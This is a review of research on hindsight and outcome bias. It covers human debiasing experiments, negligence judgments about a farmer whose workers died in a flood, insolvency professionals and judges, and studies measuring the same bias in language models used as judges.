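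*The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) tested incentives on a task that does not depend on memory. People who knew companies' actual earnings predicted what less informed people had forecast. They would have made more money by ignoring the actual earnings, but their predictions still leaned towards them. When informed people traded with one another in an experimental market, the bias in prices was about half as large as the bias in individual judgements. Prices can become less biased without any trader becoming less biased if the less biased traders have more influence on the price, so this result is little evidence of how incentives affect a single judge.

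People also fail to see that knowing the answer will make their judgments worse. In *Misperceiving the Value of Information in Predicting the Performance of Others* (2006), Loewenstein, Moore and Weber paid participants to predict how many other people would solve a puzzle. A significant number spent some of their own money to see the solution first, although seeing it made their predictions worse. In another experiment, the effect shrank as participants gained experience and saw how other people had done. Few of the other experiments gave people this kind of feedback.

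Financial incentives mainly increase effort, and Schwarz and colleagues (2007) argue that effort helps only people who already have a suitable strategy, while others will "do the wrong thing with more gusto". They cite an extensive review of incentives that found no replicated case of people violating a theory of rational choice at low stakes but following it at high stakes. Similarly, *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which encouraging trainee doctors to slow down made them take longer but did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

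### Considering the opposite

Slovic and Fischhoff reported the first clear success in 1977, in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*. In three experiments on how people judge scientific research, people who knew a study's result tended to think they could have predicted it. This effect was smaller when they had to consider how the study could have turned out differently.

Arkes, Faust and colleagues tested the method on 194 neuropsychologists in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988). The neuropsychologists read a case history and gave probabilities for three diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal or Alzheimer's disease. In the hindsight condition, they first learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct, then gave the probabilities they would have assigned without knowing it. Some participants in each condition also had to write one reason why each diagnosis might be right.

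In an experiment by Arkes and colleagues, fewer people showed hindsight bias when they had to give reasons. The result is a count of people, so it doesn't show what share of the bias remained, but Roese and Vohs describe the bias as reduced but not completely eliminated. Unlike most of the experiments on warnings, this one also had people in the foresight condition give reasons, so Arkes and colleagues could check whether doing so changes the probabilities given by people who don't know the answer.

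The method has worked in other settings, though less reliably in law. Davies found in 1987 that listing facts supporting several possible results reduced the bias, but notes made beforehand did not. Conklin describes a 1994 experiment by Lowe and Reckers in which mock jurors who had ranked the likelihood of alternative outcomes judged auditors less harshly in hindsight. According to Conklin, considering alternative outcomes made no difference when Anderson and colleagues tried it on practising state judges in 1997, but Roese and Vohs list the same study among the method's successes. Hartigan and colleagues find little evidence that the method improves clinical reasoning.

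One explanation for why considering the opposite works, when it does, is that knowing a result makes the facts that support it easier to recall, and having to argue for another result brings back facts on the other side. Roese and Vohs add that it changes how people think about causes. People looking ahead can see that many causes might combine to produce many different outcomes, but in hindsight they tend to stop at the first cause that explains what happened. Giving reasons for another outcome makes them look for causes again. Axt and To describe the benefit as greater uncertainty and less reliance on how easily a single outcome comes to mind.

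Hartigan and colleagues cite work by Hirt and Markman in which considering any alternative outcome helped about as much as considering the opposite one. This fits the idea that the method works by stopping people from relying on a single convincing story. That idea would also help explain why Fischhoff's advice and Kamin and Rachlinski's instruction failed while similar methods succeeded. People who are only told to consider alternatives can agree and keep the story they already have, which is harder when they have to write down a reason. No experiment described here compares telling people to consider alternatives with having them write down reasons, using the same case and wording, so this explanation is an inference from separate studies.

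### How considering the opposite can backfire

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) that trying to think of many alternative outcomes can increase hindsight bias. In the typical experiment of this kind, as described by Roese and Vohs, some people list two ways that things could have turned out differently and others list ten. Listing two reduces hindsight bias, but listing ten makes the actual result seem more foreseeable.

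Schwarz and his colleagues attribute this to how hard the task feels. Most people can easily think of two alternatives but struggle to think of ten. They take the struggle as a sign that there weren't many other ways for things to go, and this impression outweighs the alternatives they listed. People who have to give ten reasons for the actual result also struggle, which makes them less sure that it was foreseeable.

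A further experiment by Sanna and Schwarz (2003) supports this account. When they encouraged people to blame the difficulty of listing reasons on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room, the number of reasons no longer had these effects. What people blamed should not have mattered if the content of the lists had caused the effects. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three alternatives.

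Roese and Vohs warn that imagining a different outcome can increase hindsight bias if it draws attention to a satisfying cause of the actual one. For example, "If she had trained harder, she would have won" explains the defeat and makes it look predictable. A reviewer of the shipping memo might similarly write that the investment would have paid off if the analyst had looked more closely at the company's debts. The reviewer has then considered the opposite, but has also found a new reason to mark the memo down. "Freight rates could have risen that year" avoids this problem because it doesn't imply a fault in anyone's reasoning.

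### How large the bias is, and whether anything removes it

Two meta-analyses found that hindsight bias is small to moderate on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between people's judgements and whether they knew the result, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found a d of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). With a d of 0.39, about 65% of people who know the result give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't.

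The two meta-analyses differ on whether expertise protects people from hindsight bias. The earlier one found less bias among experts, while the later one, which defined experts more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias. Roese and Vohs conclude that expertise gives no general protection.

An average effect of this size makes remedies hard to test. Researchers would need roughly 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a remedy that halved a d of 0.39. Fischhoff had fewer than 40 per group, and Kamin and Rachlinski had about 25. A single failure in groups that small is weak evidence that a remedy doesn't work, so the evidence against simple warnings is mainly that they have failed repeatedly.

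In their replications, Chen and colleagues and Seda and colleagues both gave participants an ignore instruction and found effects of d = 0.60 and d = 0.12, respectively. Chen and colleagues' result shows that a large bias can remain despite the instruction. Neither result shows how much the instruction helped, because that would require a comparison group without it.

Hell and colleagues knew of only one manipulation that had eliminated the bias. In that study, from 1981, Hasher, Attig and Alba gave people the "correct" answers to a set of questions and later told them that those answers were wrong. Once people had this reason to distrust the answers, they could recall what they had originally thought, so their first opinions had evidently survived. In Hell and colleagues' own study, the bias nearly disappeared on questions where students had written down reasons, and was 1% in the best condition.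 In both studies, people had formed an opinion before they learned the answer.

When a judge already knows the outcome, the remedies that have worked reduce hindsight bias but don't remove it. Kamin and Rachlinski thought the only complete solution for courts might be to blind jurors to the outcome by splitting the trial in two, so that they decide whether the defendant was careless before they hear about the accident. Even this might fail in practice, because jurors can guess from the fact that there is a trial that something went wrong, and, as Conklin points out, the injured person may have to testify in front of them in a neck brace.

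## Negligence verdicts after a flood: people and models

Whether someone was negligent depends on what they should have foreseen, so a court must estimate a past risk already knowing that the harm happened. Kneer and Skoczeń studied such decisions in ten experiments, and other researchers later gave one of the stories from those experiments to language models.

### The farmer and the flood

Ms Russel grows strawberries and houses her fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She has taken precautions against flooding before, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In the neutral ending, the river stays low all season. In the bad ending, an unexpected downpour floods the lodgings overnight, and a worker and his two children die.

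In the first experiment, 169 people in the United States each read one ending and answered six questions. Two were about probability, asking how likely a flood had been and whether Russel had good reasons to expect none. The other four asked whether she was aware of a substantial risk (recklessness), whether she should have been aware of one (negligence), how blameworthy she was, and how much punishment she deserved.

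People who read about the deaths judged her more harshly on every question. On seven-point scales, the difference was about 1.0 point for negligence, 1.3 for blame and 2.0 for punishment. They also rated the flood about 13 percentage points more likely, even though their version described the downpour as a surprise.

These figures are not harshness gaps, because everyone in the first experiment learned how the season ended.

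Kneer and Skoczeń then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another measured variable. The ending seemed to affect blame through judged probability. People who read about the flood thought Russel had weaker reasons to expect a dry season, so they thought her more negligent and blamed her more. The ending had no significant effect on blame once judged probability and negligence were controlled for. But these two judgements accounted for only about a third of the effect on punishment, and the rest came directly from the ending, as in outcome bias.

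Everyone answered the questions in the same order, with probability first and punishment last. Someone who had just rated the flood as likely may have rated negligence high too, to be consistent, which would make the path through probability look stronger than it is. A later experiment, in which an expert stated the probability, is a better test.

### One ending or both

The story doesn't state the odds of a flood, so estimating a higher risk after reading that one happened is not necessarily a bias. Kneer and Skoczeń showed 84 other people both endings side by side, with a different farmer in each, to find out whether people think the ending should affect their judgment.

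Most people thought that the ending should not affect judgments of risk and negligence, which suggests that the effect among people who saw only one ending is a bias. About 80% gave the two farmers the same negligence rating, and about 80% put the two probabilities within five points of each other. The effect on blame shrank from d = 0.70 to d = 0.49. Most participants blamed the two farmers equally, so the remaining effect came from a minority. Only 49% gave the farmers equal punishment.

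About half of these people gave the two farmers different punishment ratings, which partly addresses the worry that they just wanted to look consistent. But after three deaths, a harsher punishment is easier to defend than a higher probability estimate.

Kneer and Skoczeń repeated all five experiments with a story about a man who speeds through a usually deserted junction to test a repaired car. The results were much the same. Among participants who saw both endings, 90% rated the two drivers equally negligent and 86% blamed them equally, but only 48% thought they deserved the same punishment.

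### Three remedies

The first remedy was to have people estimate the probability of a flood before they learned the ending. The second was to show them two possible endings and then tell them which one had happened. The third was to add a court scene in which an expert witness testified that the chance of a flood that year had been 5%.

The table gives the effect of the flood story's ending as d. Figures in brackets are for the second remedy's own comparison group.

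| Judgement | No remedy | Estimate first | Second ending shown | Expert says 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 0.66 | 0.57 | Not significant | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Reasons to expect no flood | 0.78 | 0.49 | Not significant | 0.25 (not significant) |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | Not significant | 0.28 (not significant) |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.48 (was 0.94) | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.44 (was 1.22) | 0.63 |

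Asking people to estimate the probability before they learned the outcome did little to reduce hindsight bias, even though they had their own estimate in front of them moments earlier. About 86% of the effect on judged probability and 80% of the effect on blame remained. When Kneer and Skoczeń pooled the two stories, estimating first significantly reduced the effect on punishment and on whether people thought the person had good reasons, but not the effect on probability, negligence or blame.

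The expert's figure removed about 85% of the effect on judged probability, and Kneer and Skoczeń consider it the best of the three remedies. The ranking is less clear for blame and punishment. In the flood story, the expert's figure left about half of each effect, while the second ending left about half of the effect on blame and 36% of the effect on punishment. In the driving story, the expert's figure was the least effective remedy for punishment, reducing d from 1.45 to 1.12, while each of the other two reduced it to 0.91.

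The expert experiment also tests whether the ending affects negligence and blame only by changing the estimated probability. With the probability fixed, the ending no longer had a significant effect on negligence, as the mediation analysis predicted, but it still affected blame (d = 0.38 for the flood and 0.40 for the car). So part of the effect on blame is direct after all, and correcting the judge's estimate of the risk won't remove that part.

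More than half of the people who read the expert's testimony still put the chance of a flood above 5%. The ending made almost no difference to their estimates, so this was not hindsight bias. They may have distrusted the expert or missed the figure. Stating the odds in a case does not guarantee that a judge will adopt them.

The second ending worked even though participants wrote nothing, which complicates the idea that considering the opposite works only when people write down reasons. But these participants read a specific alternative, whereas the jurors in Kamin and Rachlinski's mock trial had to think of most alternatives themselves. Supplying an alternative may have some of the same effect as making people write.

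### Lawyers, trustees and judges

The flood experiments tested ordinary members of the public, and professionals might be expected to do better. *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) tested people who investigate failed companies for a living, mostly insolvency lawyers, trustees and other insolvency specialists, along with a few judges. They read about a new chief executive who tries to rescue a struggling company with a risky plan.

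Unlike the flood experiments, these experiments had a foresight condition. The first study analyzed responses from 633 professionals. Half read a version that stopped before the result, and half learned that the company went bankrupt. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 11 (very good), the plan scored 7.2 without a result and 5.8 after the bankruptcy. The harshness gap for the same plan was therefore about 1.4 points (d = 0.66).

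The professionals' estimates of the risk moved much less. Those who weren't told a result put the chance of bankruptcy at 48.5%, and those who knew about the bankruptcy put it at 52.1% (d = 0.20). Some of this contrast may be due to an instruction to ignore the outcome, which came with the question about the chance of bankruptcy but not with the question about the plan, so the contrast doesn't establish that most of the harshness was outcome bias.

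In the second study, 836 professionals from around the world read a slightly altered case, and a third group learned that the company had survived. Ratings of the plan ran from 1 to 7:

| What the professionals knew | Mean rating of the plan |
|---|---|
| No result | 4.37 |
| The company went bankrupt | 3.54 |
| The company survived | 5.47 |

The harshness gap is 0.83 points and the bonus for success is 1.10, so the bonus accounts for more than half of the difference between the good and bad results.

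In this study, their estimate of the chance of bankruptcy rose from 34.0% to 41.9%, a larger shift than in the first. Strohmaier and colleagues mention no instruction to ignore the outcome for this question, but they also changed its format, asking for the probabilities of three possible endings. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show whether the instruction helped.

Professionals who knew the bankruptcy had happened held the chief executive more legally responsible in the first study but not in the second. In that second study, however, the foresight group had also read a full description of the bankruptcy before answering, presented as something that might happen. Imagining the bankruptcy may have affected their answers almost as much as knowing it had happened.

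Strohmaier and colleagues also asked how strongly the professionals believed in free will, as a rough measure of their inclination to punish. In both studies, the harshness gap for the plan was nearly twice as large among strong believers as among weak ones. Belief in free will made no difference to the bonus for success. This fits the theory that some people first want to blame someone and then find fault with the decision. But belief in free will measures that wish only indirectly, and it explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings.

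Judges show the effect too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a 2016 experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan with 84 German judges, who had one to eight years of trial experience. Those who knew that harm had occurred thought it more foreseeable, which made them more likely to find negligence. Kneer and Skoczeń found that knowing the outcome affects blame in the same way, through foreseeability. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on human and automated decisions in court, also lists hindsight bias among the biases found in experiments with professional magistrates.

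There are exceptions. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which judges successfully ignored what the police had found when deciding whether there had been sufficient grounds for a search. In a 1998 study, judges showed less hindsight bias than mock jurors. Legal training may help with some questions, but it did not prevent hindsight bias when these professionals judged how foreseeable a harm was or how good a plan had been.

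### Four models from 2023

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b on the flood story. All four are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

They repeated the human experiment in which people estimate the probability before they learn the ending and the one that shows both endings side by side, but not the plain version. The human figures comparable to their first experiment are therefore those in the "Estimate first" column above, where the largest effect is 0.83.

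Almeida and colleagues collected 100 answers from each model and told the models to reply only with numbers. In the first experiment, a model estimated the probability of a flood. It then received its own estimate, one of the endings and the six questions.

For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the ending significantly changed all six judgements, with d between 1.43 and 5.97. Gemini Pro's answers differed significantly only on the two probability questions (d = 3.00 and 2.70), but just 28 of its answers were usable. Making an estimate first clearly didn't protect the models, though it may have helped a little. Testing that would require the plain version.

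Llama 2's results need to be treated with caution because its first estimates already differed between the two groups (d = 0.60). The prompts were identical at that stage and included neither ending, so the ending can't have caused the difference. It may be due to chance, or it may have arisen because only 54 of the 100 answers were usable and the discarded ones differed from the rest.

Showing both endings affected each model differently:

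- **GPT-4** no longer gave significantly different ratings for probability, recklessness or negligence, but still assigned more blame and punishment after the flood. Its probability estimate was 50% for both farmers in all 99 usable answers, which looks more like a default than an assessment of the river.
- **Gemini Pro** showed no significant differences on any question, with only 27 usable answers.
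- **Claude 2.1** gave nearly equal probabilities. Its effect on negligence fell from 5.77 to 1.73, while its effect on blame rose from 4.47 to 6.37.
- **Llama 2** showed larger effects than before on every question except whether the farmer had good reasons.

GPT-4's judgements of risk and negligence were biased by the standard that Kneer and Skoczeń apply to people, because the outcome affected them only when the model saw one case at a time. The standard is less conclusive for Llama 2, which judged the two farmers differently even when it could compare them. Its answers could reflect a consistent rule that outcomes count, or a failure to detect that the two stories were otherwise the same.

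Neither experiment included an unfinished story for the questions on negligence, blame and punishment, so nobody can calculate a harshness gap from them. The models also judged a farmer's choice from a short description, whereas a model judge often grades a written argument.

### Why the models' effects look so large

The models' effect of 5.97 is about seven times the human maximum of 0.83. This ratio overstates the difference in bias because d is measured in standard deviations, and the models' ratings varied less. Almeida and colleagues report an average standard deviation of 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people.

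Suppose a bad outcome lowers every rating by one point on a seven-point scale, for both people and a model. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6, d is about 0.6. If the model gives almost the same answer every time, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its d is 5, even though it is no harsher than the people.

If the average standard deviation for people were 0.88 instead of 1.62, the same difference in points would give a d roughly 1.8 times as large. The largest human effect would then rise from 0.83 to about 1.5, which matches the smallest of the effects for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 but is far below the largest. Almeida and colleagues also conclude that low variance explains only part of the exaggeration.

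The correction could be much larger or smaller for any one model. The flood's effect on Claude 2.1's blame rating was 4.47 standard deviations. That is an increase of 3.9 points if the standard deviation on that question was 0.88, but only about 1.0 point, the same as for people, if it was 0.23. We can't tell which is closer from an average over four models and six questions.

The two standard deviations also measure different things. The one for people reflects disagreement between individuals with different views about risk and blame, while the one for a model reflects randomness in a single system's repeated answers, which depends partly on the temperature setting. Lowering the temperature can therefore increase d without making the model more sensitive to the outcome.

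Other legal tests have found the same uniformity. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, the sentences that versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude passed in two fictional cases varied less than those of 123 retired judges. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes less random variation among GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet than among human jurors in sexual assault cases. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which GPT gave the legally correct answer 100% of the time when asked which law applied, compared with 52% for judges. When a model's answers don't vary, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined.

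It is therefore safer to compare models with people in points on the rating scale, as the harshness gap does. Experimenters also need many different stories. A hundred answers from one model about one story give a precise estimate of how it judges that story, but little evidence of how it would judge a failed investment or a misdiagnosis.

### What newer models might do

No one appears to have published a repeat of the flood experiments with models from 2025 or 2026. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), which includes a hindsight experiment, cites two earlier tests on models. In one, Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases, and in the other, Matsuura and colleagues studied clinical timelines. The paper describes neither as a test of negligence.

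Related legal experiments disagree about whether newer models are less biased. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to rate the guilt of defendants in six simplified Polish criminal cases. They gave the incriminating evidence first in some trials and last in others, which should make no difference. The order affected both models' ratings, but GPT-5.2's less. Prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful deliberation or explicit justification did not reliably remove the effect.

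*Judge AI* (2026) found a change in the opposite direction. In the original experiment, the model did not favour the more sympathetic party, even when the researchers prompted it to. When they repeated the test on newer systems, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Llama, several did show an effect of sympathy. So we can't infer from the 2023 flood results whether current models are more or less affected by knowing the outcome.

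Many current models also reason at length before they answer, while Almeida and colleagues told theirs to give only numbers. More reasoning might reduce hindsight bias, but Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue that the bias in people comes from deliberate efforts to explain what happened, and that it does not occur when people lack the mental resources to do so. If that holds for models, a model that reasons at length about why the lodgings flooded could become more certain that the farmer should have known.

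## Probability estimates after the outcome is revealed

The flood experiments mixed judgements of risk with judgements of blame. To copy Fischhoff's experiment more closely, researchers would ask a model only how likely an event was, in one conversation without the outcome and in another with it. Few have tried this. The most careful attempt, from November 2026, tested six model configurations. When the prompt told them to set the outcome aside and give a single estimate, none showed hindsight bias on average. Without that instruction, three raised their estimates by more than 45 percentage points, though much of that rise may come from how they interpreted the question.

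### Two earlier tests

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for hindsight bias and 29 other cognitive biases. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a decision problem that differed only in the part meant to trigger the bias. GPT-4o filled in the details from 200 management scenarios, such as a manager at a drug company deciding whether to start a late-stage trial. This gave 1,000 tests per bias. The models could reason freely before choosing an answer from a scale. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models.

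The models' scores are hard to compare with the human figures. Each score is the difference between a model's two answers divided by the larger answer, and ranges from −1 to 1. In the simplest case, a rise from 10% to 20% gets the same score as a rise from 40% to 80%, although the second is four times as large in percentage points. The models are at least two years old, so the study is now mostly of historical interest.

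Matsuura and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgements of clinical timelines made with and without later data. According to An-Sheng Jhang, who reviews their work in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, knowing the outcome shifted the judgements as hindsight bias would.

This kind of shift is hard to interpret because the later part of a medical record is often good evidence about the patient's earlier condition. For example, a blood test on Wednesday is fair evidence of whether a patient had an infection on Monday, but much weaker evidence of how likely an infection looked on Monday.

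Medical records also make it difficult to create a true foresight condition, as Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) found in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* They gave four small open models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked for a diagnosis from a list of 50 groups. The models were right 25.4% of the time when the description came mainly from the record made on arrival, 39.7% with the kind of summary that benchmarks use, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge notes. The summary and the history are both supposed to describe the patient before the diagnosis, but they come from notes that doctors wrote after they knew the diagnosis.

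Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version lowered all the scores, but the gaps between them remained. Words such as "melena", a sign of bleeding in the gut, still gave clues to the answer. The hospital database has no notes of what patients said on arrival, so some of this information may have been available at the bedside. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. If an experimenter used such a text as the foresight condition, the model's first estimate would already lean towards the outcome, and the experiment would understate hindsight bias.

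*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI, covers a related problem, in which a system reads the complete record but must decide as of an earlier time. The audit counts only cases where the system explicitly relies on later evidence. The count is therefore a minimum, because a model can use a later test result without mentioning it.

Knowing the full case also changes which facts look important. In Ling (2026), *From Hindsight to Foresight*, GPT-5.5 diagnosed 181 patients by asking for information one item at a time. After three requests, it was right in 33.1% of cases. When it instead chose the three most useful facts from the completed case, with the diagnosis withheld, those facts led to the right diagnosis in 73.5% of cases. In almost two-thirds of cases, it had still not uncovered the fact it later ranked first after six requests.

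Ling measured how well the model gathers evidence, not hindsight bias. But a model judge that reads a completed case doesn't have to gather the evidence itself, so it could fault a doctor for missing a question that seems obvious but that the judge would have missed too.

### Ninety everyday scenarios

Jhang avoided most of these difficulties by using short, nontechnical scenarios from COPA, a public test of common-sense reasoning published in 2011. Each scenario describes a situation and two possible outcomes. In an invented example, a man leaves his bicycle unlocked outside a station. One outcome is that someone steals it, and the other is that it gets wet in the rain. The two outcomes need not be mutually exclusive.

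The experiment used 90 scenarios and four ways of asking about each outcome:

- **Foresight:** the model estimates how likely the outcome is, without knowing whether it happened.
- **Ignore instruction:** the model learns that the outcome happened, but the prompt tells it to set this aside and reconstruct a prediction "from the situation alone".
- **No instruction:** the model learns that the outcome happened and gets the same retrospective question, without the sentence telling it to set the outcome aside.
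- **Repeated question:** the model learns that the outcome happened and then gets the foresight question again.

The model answered each question in a fresh conversation. In one it was told that the bicycle had been stolen, and in another that it had got wet. As in Fischhoff's experiment, a general rise in estimates across the reported outcomes therefore can't be explained only by knowledge of which outcome is more plausible.

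Jhang calculated the shift for each scenario as

shift = ½ × [(H₁ − F₁) + (H₂ − F₂)]

where F₁ and F₂ are the foresight estimates for the two outcomes, and H₁ and H₂ are the estimates after the model has learned that the outcome in question happened. Suppose a model puts the theft at 30% and the rain at 40% in foresight, and at 38% and 44% in hindsight. The shift is half of 8 + 4, or 6 points. A positive shift is hindsight bias. A negative one means that the model now considers the event less likely than it did before it knew that the event happened.

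The plan, published on October 22, 2026, before the main data collection, set 5 percentage points as the smallest shift that would matter. It also listed which hypotheses Jhang would formally test on which models, based on a trial run with 15 other scenarios. The table gives the average shifts in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The fourth column is the sum of the second and third.

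| Configuration | Shift with ignore instruction | Increase without the instruction | Shift without ignore instruction | Average answer to repeated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 (−3.6 to −1.0) | 48.3 (44.1 to 52.0) | 46.0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 (−4.8 to −1.6) | 3.9 (1.7 to 6.3) | 0.8 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −1.9 (−4.0 to 0.0) | 11.0 (7.2 to 14.8) | 9.0 | 94% |
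| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −4.0 (−6.0 to −2.1) | 0.85 (0.04 to 1.76) | −3.1 | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 (−2.8 to 2.8) | 49.6 (46.2 to 53.0) | 49.6 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 (−12.2 to −3.2) | 54.1 (49.9 to 58.6) | 46.4 | 94% |

### With the ignore instruction

Jhang expected some hindsight bias to survive the instruction and formally tested for it in the first four configurations. None showed it, and all four gave estimates 1.9 to 4.0 points lower than in foresight. People rarely overcorrect like this. Fischhoff's students still gave estimates that were too high after a similar instruction.

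The overcorrection is small. All four averages are within the 5-point threshold, and the interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low reasoning just reaches zero. The formal test was only for an upward shift, so a new experiment would have to confirm the downward shifts. Only Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model included purely for comparison, had an average beyond the threshold, at −7.8 points.

A model told to disregard an outcome may overcorrect. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were within a point of its foresight estimates without the instruction but 3.2 points below them with it. It doesn't explain the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning, whose estimates were already 3.1 points below its foresight estimates without any instruction. Something else lowered them, perhaps the retrospective wording of the question. Jhang doesn't identify a cause.

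An error of this size would usually matter little for a model judge. A judge that would have estimated the risk of losing the shipping investment at 20% might estimate it at 17% after the loss, and so treat the analyst as slightly unluckier than the evidence suggests.

### Without the instruction

The instruction can remove hindsight bias only if the model has some, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had hardly any. Dropping the instruction raised its estimates by 3.9 points, but this mostly returned them to their foresight level. In Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning, dropping it raised estimates by only 0.85 points and left them below foresight. Jhang formally tested the effect of dropping the instruction only in these two configurations. Both increases passed the test for direction, and both were below the 5-point threshold.

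The other four configurations gave very different results. With the outcome revealed, estimates from Gemini 3.8 Flash at low reasoning were 9 points above its foresight estimates, close to the 10.8-point difference Fischhoff found in people. Estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B rose by 46 to 50 points.

These much larger effects were not part of the formal tests. The trial run had suggested that in three of the four configurations, 90 scenarios would be too few to detect a 5-point effect reliably, probably because the effect varied so much between scenarios. The intervals are still far from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the effects.

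The remaining share is about −0.05 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0 for gpt-oss-120b, and −0.2 for both Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low reasoning. On this measure the instruction removed the whole effect in these four configurations, compared with a remaining share of about 0.85 for Fischhoff's students. The measure is uninformative for the other two configurations, which had little or no upward shift to remove. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a change of only 4 points produces a remaining share of about −4, which could be mistaken for a huge overcorrection.

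### Bias, or a literal answer?

A rise of 46 points is more than four times what Fischhoff found, which suggests that the models may have been answering a different question. Someone who is told that a bicycle was stolen and then asked for the probability of the theft could reasonably say 100%, because it happened. That answer is correct given what the person now knows, but it doesn't show how predictable the theft was.

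Several details of the results fit this explanation. When GPT-6.1 Sol got the foresight question again after learning the outcome, it answered 100% every time. If it also answered 100% every time to the retrospective question without the instruction, its foresight estimates must have averaged 54%, which would be ordinary for a mixture of likely and less likely outcomes. Jhang also used a standard ending for the probability questions, and the example printed in full ends with "What is the probability that the statement is true?" If the hindsight prompts also ended this way, they invited a literal answer.

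Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning, the two configurations with little or no upward shift, also stand out on the repeated question. They gave an average of about 75%, even though they had been told that the event happened. They seem to have interpreted the question as asking how likely such an event is in general, and knowing the outcome gives less reason to move that estimate towards 100%.

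The result for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low reasoning is harder to explain. It answered 94% on average to the repeated question, so it often gave the literal answer of 100%, but its retrospective estimates rose by only 9 points. It could have a moderate hindsight bias in most scenarios, or it could have given the literal answer in a minority of them. If its foresight estimates averaged 50%, answering 100% about one time in five and showing no bias otherwise would produce about the same average rise. The distribution of its answers would show which explanation is correct.

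People's answers also depend on how they understand the question. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had participants estimate the same probabilities three times in a row under different instructions. Participants who already knew the outcome gave lower estimates when the instructions changed from hindsight to foresight. Some of what psychologists have measured as hindsight bias may therefore be participants trying to give the answer they think is expected.

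Asking "How likely did this look beforehand?" should be enough if the model has misread the question, but it may not help if learning the outcome has changed how the model weighs the situation. In either case, a judge that still puts the risk at 100% will conclude that an analyst who said 20% was badly wrong.

### More reasoning and more estimates

Without the instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted by 9.0 points at low reasoning and −3.1 at high reasoning, so it did better when it reasoned more. Oeberst and Goeckenjan's account of deliberate explanation would suggest the opposite, that longer reasoning makes hindsight bias worse. But the comparison is rough, because Jhang collected part of the high-reasoning data later than the rest. The two settings also differed by 18 points on the repeated question, which suggests that reasoning may have changed how the model interpreted the estimation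 task.

The study's main purpose was to test another possible remedy, having a model give five estimates with a weight for each and then taking the weighted average. With the ignore instruction in place, this raised the shift in every configuration except GPT-6.1 Sol. The shift went from −4.0 to 0.5 in Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning, and from −3.2 to −1.4 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both changes passed the formal test for direction, though neither averaged as much as 5 points.

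When told to ignore the outcome, gpt-oss-120b showed no hindsight bias if it gave a single estimate, but changing the answer format increased the shift from 0 to 6.2 points (95% interval 3.6 to 8.8). This comparison was not among the formal tests, but it suggests that the instruction does not reliably remove the bias.

Asking a model for five estimates is different from asking it to consider the opposite, because it can produce five similar numbers without giving any reason why the outcome might have been different.

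### How far the result carries

COPA has been public for 15 years, so the models may have seen its scenarios in training together with the more plausible outcome. A foresight estimate for that outcome could already contain some hindsight. Jhang therefore describes the measure as a shift in reconstructed predictions and does not claim that the foresight estimates are free of prior knowledge.

The foresight estimates are also noisy. When Jhang repeated the single-estimate questions for 12 of the scenarios, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same number both times in 70 of 96 pairs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 45 and gpt-oss-120b in 36. Random variation should mostly cancel out over 180 outcomes, so it is unlikely to have produced the negative averages on its own, but it makes the shift in any single scenario unreliable.

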